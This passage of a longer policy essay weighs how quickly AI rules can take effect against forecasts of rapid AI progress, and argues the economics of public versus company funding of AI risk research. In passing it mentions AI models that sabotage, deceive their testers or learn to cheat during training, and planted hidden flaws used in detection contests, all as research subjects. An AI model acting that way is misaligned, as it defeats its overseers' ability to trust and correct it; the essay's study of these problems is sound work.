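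The horizons are much less certain. In January METR had human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. By May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The new version of METR's tests has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

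A longer horizon on tidy software tasks may therefore be weak evidence of ability on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

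These two findings have different consequences for lawmakers. If real work lags behind the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, and capability doubles every four months, the lag gives lawmakers about 20 extra months, but only once. Slower growth would help them far more, because AI would advance less during every later delay. But the evidence is limited to four months of data from one company, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead.

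Lawmakers partly choose how far rules lag behind AI research. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, legislators rewrote the proposal to cover the models behind it, but the Commission could enforce those duties only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it in late September 2025. It could start quickly because companies write their own safety frameworks, so no agency had to write standards first, but this also lets companies comply by doing very little.

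### The SAFE AI Act and the 2027 forecasts

The wait for the SAFE AI Act is longer. Even if it became law on 3 January 2027, the first day of the next Congress, the measures with an 18-month delay would not apply until July 2028.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects the most important changes to come sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

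Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. A straight-line projection of models' research judgement gave July or September 2027, and their other simple extrapolations gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that matched METR's figures, gave February 2027. Nearly all of these dates fall before government evaluators could start work under the Act.

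There are good reasons to doubt the precise dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they calculated three months later. The world may have changed in those three months, but they may also have read too much into one heavily redacted report with a wide margin of error.

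Some forecasts, however, have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated one of about 12 hours, up from five, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra already thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

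Even lawmakers who doubt the 2027 forecasts have reason to worry about an 18-month wait for evaluators. If they give the forecasts a one-in-five chance of being right, they should see the same chance that the evaluators will arrive after the event they were hired to watch for. The bill seems designed with this risk in mind, since the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. But at first, the official deciding whether to use that power would have no evaluators inside the companies to report what was happening.

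### Broad duties and detailed rules

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by writing a broad duty into law, such as keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, and letting an agency set the detailed rules. The agency can then change a definition in months, without waiting for Congress to pass a new law.

American drug law shows how quickly rules can adapt. Chemists used to evade drug bans by slightly altering a banned molecule. In 1984 Congress let the government ban a new drug temporarily on 30 days' notice, and two years later it extended the law to substances "substantially similar" to banned ones. An AI regulator could have a similar power to regulate models based on what they can do, regardless of how much compute went into them.

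The drug law also has limits. Makers of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, produced new variants faster than officials could list them, so in 2018 the government temporarily banned the entire family. Scientists complained that the ban made it harder to study variants that might be harmless or even useful. A broad AI rule could similarly hinder safety researchers, who sometimes need to build a model that behaves badly in order to study it.

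In the United States, agencies also face more skeptical courts than when Scherer wrote. Since 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic importance. A company could challenge a new definition in court and delay it until it was no longer useful. Congress can reduce this risk by stating plainly that the agency may change the threshold and on what grounds.

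Some people would give bodies outside government a larger role in oversight. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with industry leaders and members of Congress. It proposes that government and industry set standards together, with a market of private auditors to check compliance. Engineers can revise a technical standard more easily than Congress can revise a statute. But AI companies would employ most of the people qualified to write these standards, and would have reason to prefer ones they already met.

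### Rules for companies instead of models

A law can also avoid relying on compute, whose link to ability keeps shifting, by covering all of a company's research once the company is large enough. Revenue is the simplest test of size because accountants already measure it. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a company like Safe Superintelligence can do advanced research long before it sells anything.

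Research spending is a better basis than revenue for deciding which AI developers to regulate. Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed using it in 2025. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion, spent $1.5 billion a year on AI research and sold nothing would fall below any revenue threshold but above a spending threshold of $1 billion. The rule would then apply to everything the laboratory did, including experiments with small models and heavy use of compute after training.

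Companies could try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting into affiliates or by paying for compute with shares, so the law would need rules on how to count both. It would also have to separate frontier research from work such as a retailer's product recommendations. This would be tedious but possible, since US companies already sort their research costs for tax purposes. A more basic weakness is that an efficient laboratory may not need to spend much. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost under $6 million, though that figure left out earlier experiments and the cost of its chips. A sensible law would probably cover any developer that exceeded a threshold for either spending or compute.

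### Evaluators inside the company

Resident evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, depend less on definitions than any of these tests do, because someone who works in the building can notice a worrying result before anyone has written a rule about it. METR says one of its time-horizon evaluations takes at least one to two weeks. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 8% in two weeks, far less than it would grow during an 18-month wait.

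The United States has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them to another site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Bank supervision carries the same risk. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released secret recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs, the bank they supervised.

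AI companies could also hire away government evaluators by offering several times their salary. Working on site at a company helps only if the evaluators know what to test. If METR's specialists find frontier models hard to measure, a newly recruited government team will too. On-site evaluators would still see how the company uses its models and handles warnings, which no benchmark can measure.

### Expiry dates and automatic triggers

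An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule, but even three years is a long time in AI research. The draft Great American AI Act sets that limit on its freeze of state laws. An ability that doubled every four months would grow by a factor of 512 in that time.

Legislators may also renew a rule without much thought, or let a useful one lapse by accident. Congress repeatedly extended the temporary ban on fentanyl variants before making it permanent in 2025. That autumn, a widely supported law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired during a government shutdown.

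A rule could instead start or tighten when models reach a specified level of ability. For example, Congress could require outside evaluators to approve internal use once AI does half of a company's research work. The rule would then take effect without waiting for another vote. But someone has to decide when the condition is met, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold suggest that this should be an outside evaluator rather than the company. Outside evaluation is also difficult, because METR is having the most trouble measuring the abilities that matter most.

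### Preparing powers in advance

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the ability to regulate now but postpone most regulation. They want reporting duties, whistleblower protections, secure channels between allied governments, capacity to test models before deployment, and definitions that officials can update without new legislation. They argue that if governments wait until the danger is unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

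People who disagree about AI can agree on preparing the government to act. Taxpayers will have paid for some unneeded experts if the danger proves small, but if it proves large, the government will have the legal authority to act and people who understand the technology. A prepared government might have acted more narrowly than the Commerce Department did in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

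Winter and Bullock say their measures would have only a negligible effect on innovation. That is plausible for whistleblower protection, but less so for compulsory testing before release, which could delay every major model. Their approach also leaves open who decides when to regulate, and on what evidence. A president could leave the powers unused because he dislikes strict rules, or use them against a company that had annoyed him. And if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there may be no quiet period in which to prepare.

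### Starting early

Supporters of regulation often argue that because lawmaking is slow, legislators should start sooner. If a rule takes effect 18 months after it passes and the danger is 24 months away, legislators have six months to pass it. If they waited a year for better evidence, the rule would take effect six months after the danger arrived.

But an early rule may be wrong and stay wrong, as the Locomotive Act's speed limits did. Sometimes this happens because legislators have other priorities. In 1986 Congress let the police obtain emails without a warrant if they had been stored for more than 180 days, when hardly anyone left messages on a server that long. Thirty years later, after most people had started to keep emails that long and a court had called warrantless searches of email unconstitutional, the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate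 never passed the bill.

Wallsten and colleagues fear that something similar will happen with AI. They counted more than 1,400 state and federal AI bills in about two years, and thought there was very little evidence about what to regulate, or even whether to regulate at all. They wanted the government to measure before regulating, using definitions that could change later. Since then, companies' own incident reports have supplied a good deal of evidence, but not enough to write a detailed safety standard.

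A standard that depends on how the technology works could be obsolete within a year. A duty to report break-ins or admit inspectors depends much less on such details, and would probably still make sense if the 2027 forecasts were wrong by a decade. Compute thresholds are somewhere in between. They are useful for deciding whom to inspect first, provided that officials can change the threshold and still inspect companies below it.

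## The case for public funding of AI risk research

A government that knows too little to write a detailed safety standard can still pay people to find out what the standard should require. But the main economic argument for public funding depends on who benefits from the research, and it would hold even if good rules were easy to write.

### The public-good condition

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition in 1954. A firm pays for one more research project only if the benefit to the firm itself covers the cost. Society should pay for one more project whenever the benefits to everyone, added together, cover the cost. If a project costs c and is worth b₁ to one firm or person, b₂ to another and so on, the two conditions are:

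- Firm i pays if bᵢ ≥ c.
- Society should pay if b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≥ c.

The benefits add up because everyone can use a published finding at the same time.

Suppose a method for detecting sabotage by AI models would cost $10 million to develop. Once published, it would be worth $4 million to each of five developers and $30 million to the public, which would suffer fewer accidents. The total benefit would be $50 million, five times the cost. But no developer would fund it alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. Three developers could split the cost and each still gain, but each would rather be one of the two that pay nothing.

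The government could pay the whole $10 million, or it could offer one developer $6 million or slightly more and let the developer pay the rest. Either way, the work gets done and society is $40 million better off. The argument therefore supports public money, but the case for public laboratories needs a further reason, such as distrust of what a company would report.

The subsidy also costs taxpayers less than the full grant. Taxes discourage some work and investment, and US budget guidance long put this loss at 25 cents for every dollar raised. At that rate, the subsidy costs society an extra $1.5 million and the full grant an extra $2.5 million, both small compared with the gain.

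In practice, a subsidy has two weaknesses. Officials don't know that the method is worth $4 million to the developer, so the developer could claim it is worth only $1 million and ask for $9 million. And if the developer keeps the method secret, the other four get nothing and only one company's models become safer. The government would therefore have to make publication a condition of the subsidy.

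The condition also applies to the next project, and not to safety research as a whole. In this example every project costs $10 million, and the third is the sabotage detector:

| Project | Worth to the keenest developer | Worth to everyone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15m | $90m | The developer pays unaided |
| 2 | $11m | $70m | The developer pays unaided |
| 3 | $4m | $50m | Worth doing, but needs outside money |
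| 4 | $2m | $20m | Worth doing, but needs outside money |
| 5 | $1m | $8m | Not worth doing |

Although projects 1 and 2 are the most valuable, public money spent on them would mostly replace money the company would have spent anyway. It would do the most good on projects 3 and 4, unless a donor has already paid for them. In practice, officials don't have the information in these columns and have to guess it.

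Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says frontier developers provide too little safety research because its costs are fixed and come early, while many of its benefits go to others. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not pay for the article. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about public research in general. It names interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), cybersecurity and privacy as areas that offer any one company little short-term return. It adds that public research usually attracts private research instead of displacing it, which is plausible for basic science but less so for work that a company was about to do anyway.

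### Public goods and product development

Some AI risk research is not a public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues distinguish public goods from "club goods" such as satellite networks. Many people can use a club good at once, but its provider can shut out those who don't pay. A safety technique that a company keeps secret is a club good, because other companies could use it too but can't get access to it.

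Work that customers will pay for, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing court cases, is mostly product development and needs little public funding. General methods for telling whether a model is deceiving its testers are much closer to a public good, as are negative results. If a popular safety technique doesn't work, every developer would benefit from knowing, but a company that sells models trained with it has little reason to pay for a study that might show this.

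Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to classify. Designing a good test helps everyone, but running it on one company's unreleased model is more like a crash test, which carmakers pay for themselves. Test questions also become less useful once published, because they may end up in the training data of later models. A government that pays for a test may therefore have to keep part of it secret.

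The boundary is least clear for research on making models follow instructions, which also helped make Anthropic and OpenAI prominent, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap "safety-capability entanglement", and add that some safety work needs highly capable AI. A grant-maker could ask whether any company would still pay for a project if its rivals got the results on the same day. If so, the project probably doesn't need public money.

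### McGinnis's research grants

McGinnis wanted the US government to support research on friendly AI, but he thought it knew too little to write clear requirements for such a project. It could not even describe the finished product well enough to offer a prize for it.

Prizes work best when anyone can see who has won. In 2007 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave $2 million to the team whose driverless car won a 60-mile race through mock city traffic. There is no comparable test for friendly AI, because a system that has behaved well for a year might still behave badly in a new situation.

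He proposed copying the National Institutes of Health instead. Scientists would submit proposals, and panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose among them, favouring projects designed both to advance AI and to build in safeguards. The programme would start out "quite modest and inexpensive", and the government would expand it once it had shown results.

Under the scheme, reviewers only have to compare proposals, and they can agree that one experiment is better designed than another without agreeing on what a safe superintelligence would look like. Starting small also makes sense if nobody knows which approach will work, since a failed programme would waste little money.

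But defining friendly AI becomes a problem again when the government decides whether to expand the programme. McGinnis wanted proof that the programme advanced friendly AI, which is hard to supply without a definition. In practice, officials would probably count papers, citations and trained students, which measure activity better than safety.

McGinnis's panels would also have paid for capability research. He wanted friendly AI to have a head start over other kinds so that it could help people find defences against them. His second reason for public support was that he expected advanced AI to help governments foresee the effects of new technologies. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would want to drop the capability research and pay only for safeguards.

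Prizes have become more practical since 2010, at least for narrow goals. Researchers can now plant a hidden flaw in a model and see who finds it, which gives a contest a clear winner. A 2022 contest offered $50,000 in prizes for this kind of work. A detector that finds planted flaws may still miss one that arose by accident, so prizes could supplement grants but not replace them.

### Present costs and the speed of review

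*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) shows how far universities have fallen behind companies since McGinnis wrote. In 2017, Google spent less than $1,000 on computing for its first transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. In 2023, it spent almost $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Princeton announced it would buy 300 Nvidia H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced 350,000. Most academics with any chips had between one and eight.

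A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which would be 26 years on Princeton's 300 chips. McGinnis's panels therefore could not expect a university to build a friendly AI that rivals the frontier models. Governments can afford many more chips. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre has over 10,000 H100s for academics, which could finish the same run in about 290 days if no one else used them.

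However, researchers can do much risk research on existing open-weight models, without training a new frontier model. Princeton's chips could hold 16 copies of one such model, Kimi K3, at once. Each copy needs 18 H100s. A grant of $250,000 a year, a common size at NIH, would rent only 14 around the clock at $2 an hour each, with nothing left for salaries. A programme modelled on NIH would therefore have to provide shared computers as well as grants, or limit most projects to smaller models.

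Staff are expensive too. Klyman and colleagues put average pay for a US computer science professor at $113,000 a year and total pay for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020. If few people can do the work, some of the extra grant money may only raise their pay. Their brief comes from a Stanford institute that would gain from more public money for universities, but its figures on chips come mostly from the buyers' announcements.

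In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) conclude that universities should judge the quality of research, keep it reproducible and act as a counterweight to private interests, rather than try to compete with companies at the frontier. That role would suit the half of McGinnis's scheme concerned with safeguards.

Peer review is also slow. A proposal that reaches NIH in early February usually goes before a panel in June or July, and the work can start in September or December at the earliest. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow three- to fivefold over those seven to ten months. NIH turns down roughly four in five applications, and many of the scientists it rejects reapply in a later round.

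The delay does most harm to studies of a particular model, because the model may be obsolete before the money arrives. It matters less for work on how neural networks represent information, since the findings may apply to later models. Funders can also move faster. Fast Grants, a private programme set up in April 2020 for research on Covid-19, promised decisions within 48 hours. A quick decision means less checking, which is reasonable for a $50,000 experiment but unwise for a $50 million laboratory.

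Careful review may also achieve less than expected for the time and money it takes. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 real NIH applications. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. These applications were all fairly strong, so panels may still be good at rejecting weak ones. But a funder that shortened the review of strong applications might lose very little.

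The cautious start McGinnis proposed is harder to defend now than in 2010. A programme that began with $10 million and doubled after each yearly review would take nearly seven years to reach $1 billion, which is roughly what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. If the forecasts of highly capable AI by 2027 or 2028 are even roughly right, most of that money would come too late.

### What drug trials show about funders

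Company money may also change what researchers find. This is a separate argument for public money from the public-good argument, which is about how much research gets done. Google itself argued this way when it responded to criticism from the Campaign for Accountability by pointing out that Oracle, a Google competitor, had funded the group.

The best evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

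Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though Cochrane rated this evidence as low quality. Harms are the closest equivalent to AI risk, but only four papers compared findings about them, and their combined result was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

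The company studies did about as well as other studies on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers concluded that company sponsorship introduces a bias that the usual checks miss. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's. Part of the gap may have an innocent cause, since companies prefer to test drugs they expect to work.

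An earlier review of 30 studies, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found a larger effect. The odds of a result that favoured the sponsor were about four times as high in company-funded research. If 50 out of 100 studies with other funding had a favourable result, about 80 out of 100 company-funded studies would. Company-funded research was also less likely to be published.

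### Company money in academic AI

Nobody has made the same comparison for AI. The existing studies mostly count financial ties, or look at which topics researchers choose.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. The share was 58% among those who had written about AI ethics. When they also counted past jobs and company-funded graduate study, they found ties to these companies for 32 of the 33 ethics researchers whose history they could trace.

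These figures don't suggest that companies single out ethicists, because the share for all professors working on AI was also 58%. The websites didn't give enough information on another 118 professors, and four elite departments may not be typical. Abdalla and Abdalla also say they can't prove any intent to influence research. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone", which is direct evidence of pressure on wording, but the pressure was on employees, not professors.

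Counting papers gives a much lower figure than counting people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of the papers acknowledged company funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The 10% is a minimum, because scientists may not have acknowledged all their funding. Company-funded papers were three times as likely as other funded papers to become highly cited. Better chips and data could explain that as easily as undue influence.

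A paper's acknowledgements may leave out many ties to industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X, some of which also build frontier AI. About half (49%) had an author with recent ties that the journals' rules would normally require them to disclose, but readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

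The ties were also unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This is consistent with companies preferring to pay for research on users' mistakes. But the study can't show whether the money changed researchers' interests or went to researchers whose interests already suited the companies.

Public grants wouldn't automatically avoid the problem of company ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent ties among 34% of the academic editors and about 30% of the named peer reviewers. A government panel on AI would recruit from a similar pool, and excluding everyone with ties might remove many of the people who understand frontier models.

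### Which safety topics companies study

Strauss and colleagues come closest to testing whether company research on AI safety is slanted. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. For papers with authors from several institutions, they divided credit by each institution's share of the authors.

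Company papers concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came largely from universities. The report emphasises that only 4% of company papers dealt with what it considers high-risk areas of everyday use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. But universities neglected these areas almost as much, with only 6% of their papers covering them.

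Companies and universities differ more on individual topics. Misinformation, which mainly harms people other than the companies' customers, accounted for about 0.5% of the companies' papers and 1.5% of the universities'. Problems with accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors, annoy customers, and they accounted for 1.6% of the companies' papers and 0.8% of the universities'. The numbers are small (eight company papers on misinformation, for example) and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, but they fit the public-good argument well.

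Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% compared with 12%). Someone mainly worried about losing control of AI might think the companies chose better topics. Strauss and colleagues disagree, and attribute the choice partly to commercial motives and partly to an ideology of existential risk. The dispute is about which dangers matter most, which their data can't settle. The data also exclude any research the companies didn't publish.

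*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared how developers and outsiders report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. It scored each report from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because a developer's report got a zero for every subject it skipped, while outside papers entered the sample because they had evaluated at least one subject.

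Public ownership didn't seem to help. In reports published with a new model, companies averaged 0.56 and government developers 0.36. The number of government models was probably small, but the result suggests that anyone who builds a model may be reluctant to discuss its faults. This is a reason to separate the evaluator from the builder, even when both work for the state. One company interviewee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

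### What carries over to AI

Companies can probably influence AI research in three ways already seen in medicine: choosing convenient questions, leaving unfavorable results unpublished, and describing mixed results too favorably. The tobacco industry often chose convenient questions. By 1986 its research council had spent more than $130 million on independent science, but Abdalla and Abdalla report that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Much of that work was good science, and even accurate findings could draw attention away from cigarettes.

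The drug-trial figures don't apply directly to AI, so it would be wrong to assume that company-funded safety research is 27% too favorable. A drug trial tests whether a product beats an alternative, so it is usually clear which result the sponsor wants. An AI company, however, may gain from an alarming result. A finding that its model is dangerously good at hacking can advertise the model's ability or support rules that burden competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published embarrassing research on their own systems.

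Medicine also has better tools than AI research for catching bias. Many trials test similar drugs in similar ways, and researchers often have to register a trial before it starts, which makes it harder to hide a failure. AI researchers rarely have to register an experiment, and by the time someone tries to repeat it, the company may have withdrawn the model. The lack of proven bias in AI research is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

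A government could test fairly cheaply whether developer funding biases research on AI risk. It could give the same model to several teams, pay a randomly chosen half of them itself, and let the developer pay the rest. If the developer's teams consistently found fewer dangers, that would be better evidence of bias than any available now.

Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. Politicians can steer a public body, and an evaluator who takes no company money may still depend on a company for access, as METR did at Anthropic. Reuel and colleagues note that only developers hold reliable data on some subjects, such as the energy used in training. Without access, even an honest, independent researcher may know very little.

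### Who should choose the questions

Some people would want public funding even if company-funded research were perfectly accurate, because companies would still choose the questions. AI developers expose everyone to some risk, including people who never use their products. The choice of which dangers to study first depends partly on values. A donor worried about extinction and a parent worried about chatbots would spend the same $10 million differently, and better data wouldn't make them agree. Supporters of public funding argue that the public should have a say in what researchers look for because it bears the risk.

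In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that the US government should build its own AI models, under political oversight and with public input. In their view, non-profits can't take the government's place because donors are fickle and leaders change. Their example is OpenAI, which they say effectively abandoned its non-profit origins. They were writing about models, but the point about donors applies equally to risk research, since a few foundations now provide most of its funding.

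If donors hire most of the people qualified to study AI risk, their priorities become the field's priorities, and voters can't remove those donors. Donors can answer that they take nothing from the public by paying for research it didn't choose, but that is true only of each grant taken separately.

Voters may also choose badly, for example by favouring familiar harms over unlikely catastrophes or wanting quick results from research that takes ten years. McGinnis's panels wouldn't satisfy the argument from legitimacy, because computer scientists, like donors, are unelected.

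Medical research offers a compromise, in which Congress decides roughly how much goes to cancer or to heart disease and scientists choose the projects. The US Army's breast cancer programme, which began in 1992 after a campaign by patients, also gives patients' advocates a vote on its review panels. A programme for AI risk research could let the legislature divide the money among broad kinds of risk and let specialists choose the experiments. Elected officials would then be responsible for the value judgements without having to evaluate a method for interpreting a neural network.

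### Safety as a global public good

People in many countries bear the risk from AI, so Blomquist and colleagues ask whether AI safety is a global public good, like a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. If it is, governments may wait for each other to pay for it, just as companies do.

Suppose the sabotage detector's $50 million of benefits is spread across the world, with $8 million going to the United States, $7 million to China, $2 million to Britain and the rest to everyone else. No government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would pay the $10 million cost alone, even though the world would gain a net $40 million. If the American share were $12 million, the United States would pay even if no other country contributed. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might fill this role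 in AI safety, though they warn that acting separately could also contribute to a race between those powers.

Actual spending doesn't fit the model very well. Britain has a much smaller economy than the United States and no frontier developer as large as OpenAI, but AISI's budget is several times CAISI's. Britain presumably gets other things for its money, such as expertise and influence. The temptation to free-ride evidently doesn't stop a middle-sized country from paying.

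The global argument for funding safety research is also a reason to share the results with everyone, including rivals. But a technique that makes a model reliably follow orders would also make it more useful to an army. Governments will probably share methods for detecting sabotage more readily than methods for training obedient agents.

Safety research is also a different kind of public good from safety itself. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that public goods differ in how individual efforts combine. A research discovery depends on the best effort, because one success can serve everyone, while a sea wall protects an island only as well as its lowest section. Finding a safety method is like the discovery, so a single rich government could pay for it. Using the method is more like the wall if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe. Public research money can make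 safety cheaper for that developer, but it can't make the developer use the method. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a shared responsibility must not weaken the accountability of the companies and states that build the most advanced systems.

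## The case for private funding of AI risk research

The companies that build the most advanced systems can study them most easily, and a simple argument from fairness says they should pay for that research. Donors have no models of their own to study, but they also have no product to protect and can move large sums faster than most governments.

### What companies can do that outsiders can't

Suppose a researcher suspects that part of a model's training has taught it to cheat. If she works for the developer, she can read the training records, repeat some of the training without the suspect rewards and compare the two models. If the change helps, her colleagues can use it in the next model. An outsider with only the finished model can show that it cheats, but has to guess why and then persuade the company to act.

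OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for private funding of in-house work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. It also concedes that the companies have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of research.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, has come to a similar view. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a developer, a view he calls "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. He still thinks some work, such as experiments that need full access to a frontier model's internals, is easiest to do inside a company. But he thinks company researchers come to see that work as the important part, and that groupthink helps keep them within a narrow range of strategies.

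The fairness argument is that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. If taxpayers fund the research that makes a chatbot safe enough to sell, they subsidise the chatbot. If the developer pays instead, the price includes the cost of safety, so the people who use AI bear it. This argument doesn't settle who should choose the research, since a company can pay for studies that other people design and carry out.

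### What a provider gains from a safer model

Companies also pay for some safety work out of self-interest. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out how much. The model has one provider of a language model and at least two competing companies that build on it, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly. The players act in this order:

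1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. The provider and each agency bargain separately over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

Each agency's cost per sale is c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the agency adds. Safety training cannot reduce the cost a, while b is the size of the avoidable accident costs. A higher β means that accidents fall faster as safety data increases. If β is 1, doubling k + n^ρ halves the avoidable cost. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the agency's particular task.

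The provider gains from safety because agencies will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble, but it gets only part of what they save. Suppose $3 million of extra safety training would save each of five agencies $1 million. If the provider can bargain for half of each saving, its fees rise by only $2.5 million, so it skips the training. The agencies would pay the $3 million between them, but each one bargains alone, and only after the provider has decided whether to do the training.

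Competition between the agencies pushes the other way. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency that gains $7 by cutting its accident costs takes $4 of that from its rivals, so the industry gains only $3. Each agency therefore aims for more safety than would maximise the industry's profits, about 53% more if β is 1. But competition also reduces each agency's sales and profits, so each one aims for less safety as more agencies are added.

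The industry's profits are a poor standard for the public, so Tsoy also calculates "market welfare", which adds consumers' gains from the service to those profits. By this standard, the five agencies aim about 3% too low. If their services were more alike (above roughly 0.6 on the scale), they would aim too high.

The provider's shortfall can be much larger. If ρ is 0.5 and the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it uses only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies do some safety training themselves, they make up the difference and the chatbots end up just as safe. But five companies then pay for work that one could have done for all of them.

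### Audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy also works out what several policies would do, assuming that the government enforces them perfectly:

| Policy | Effect on the safety of the chatbots | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the agencies' chatbots | Raises it if the standard is above what agencies would choose anyway | Lower profits, and agencies may stop using AI |
| Audit that requires a minimum from the provider | Never lowers it, though agencies may do less themselves | Lower profits, and the provider may leave the market |
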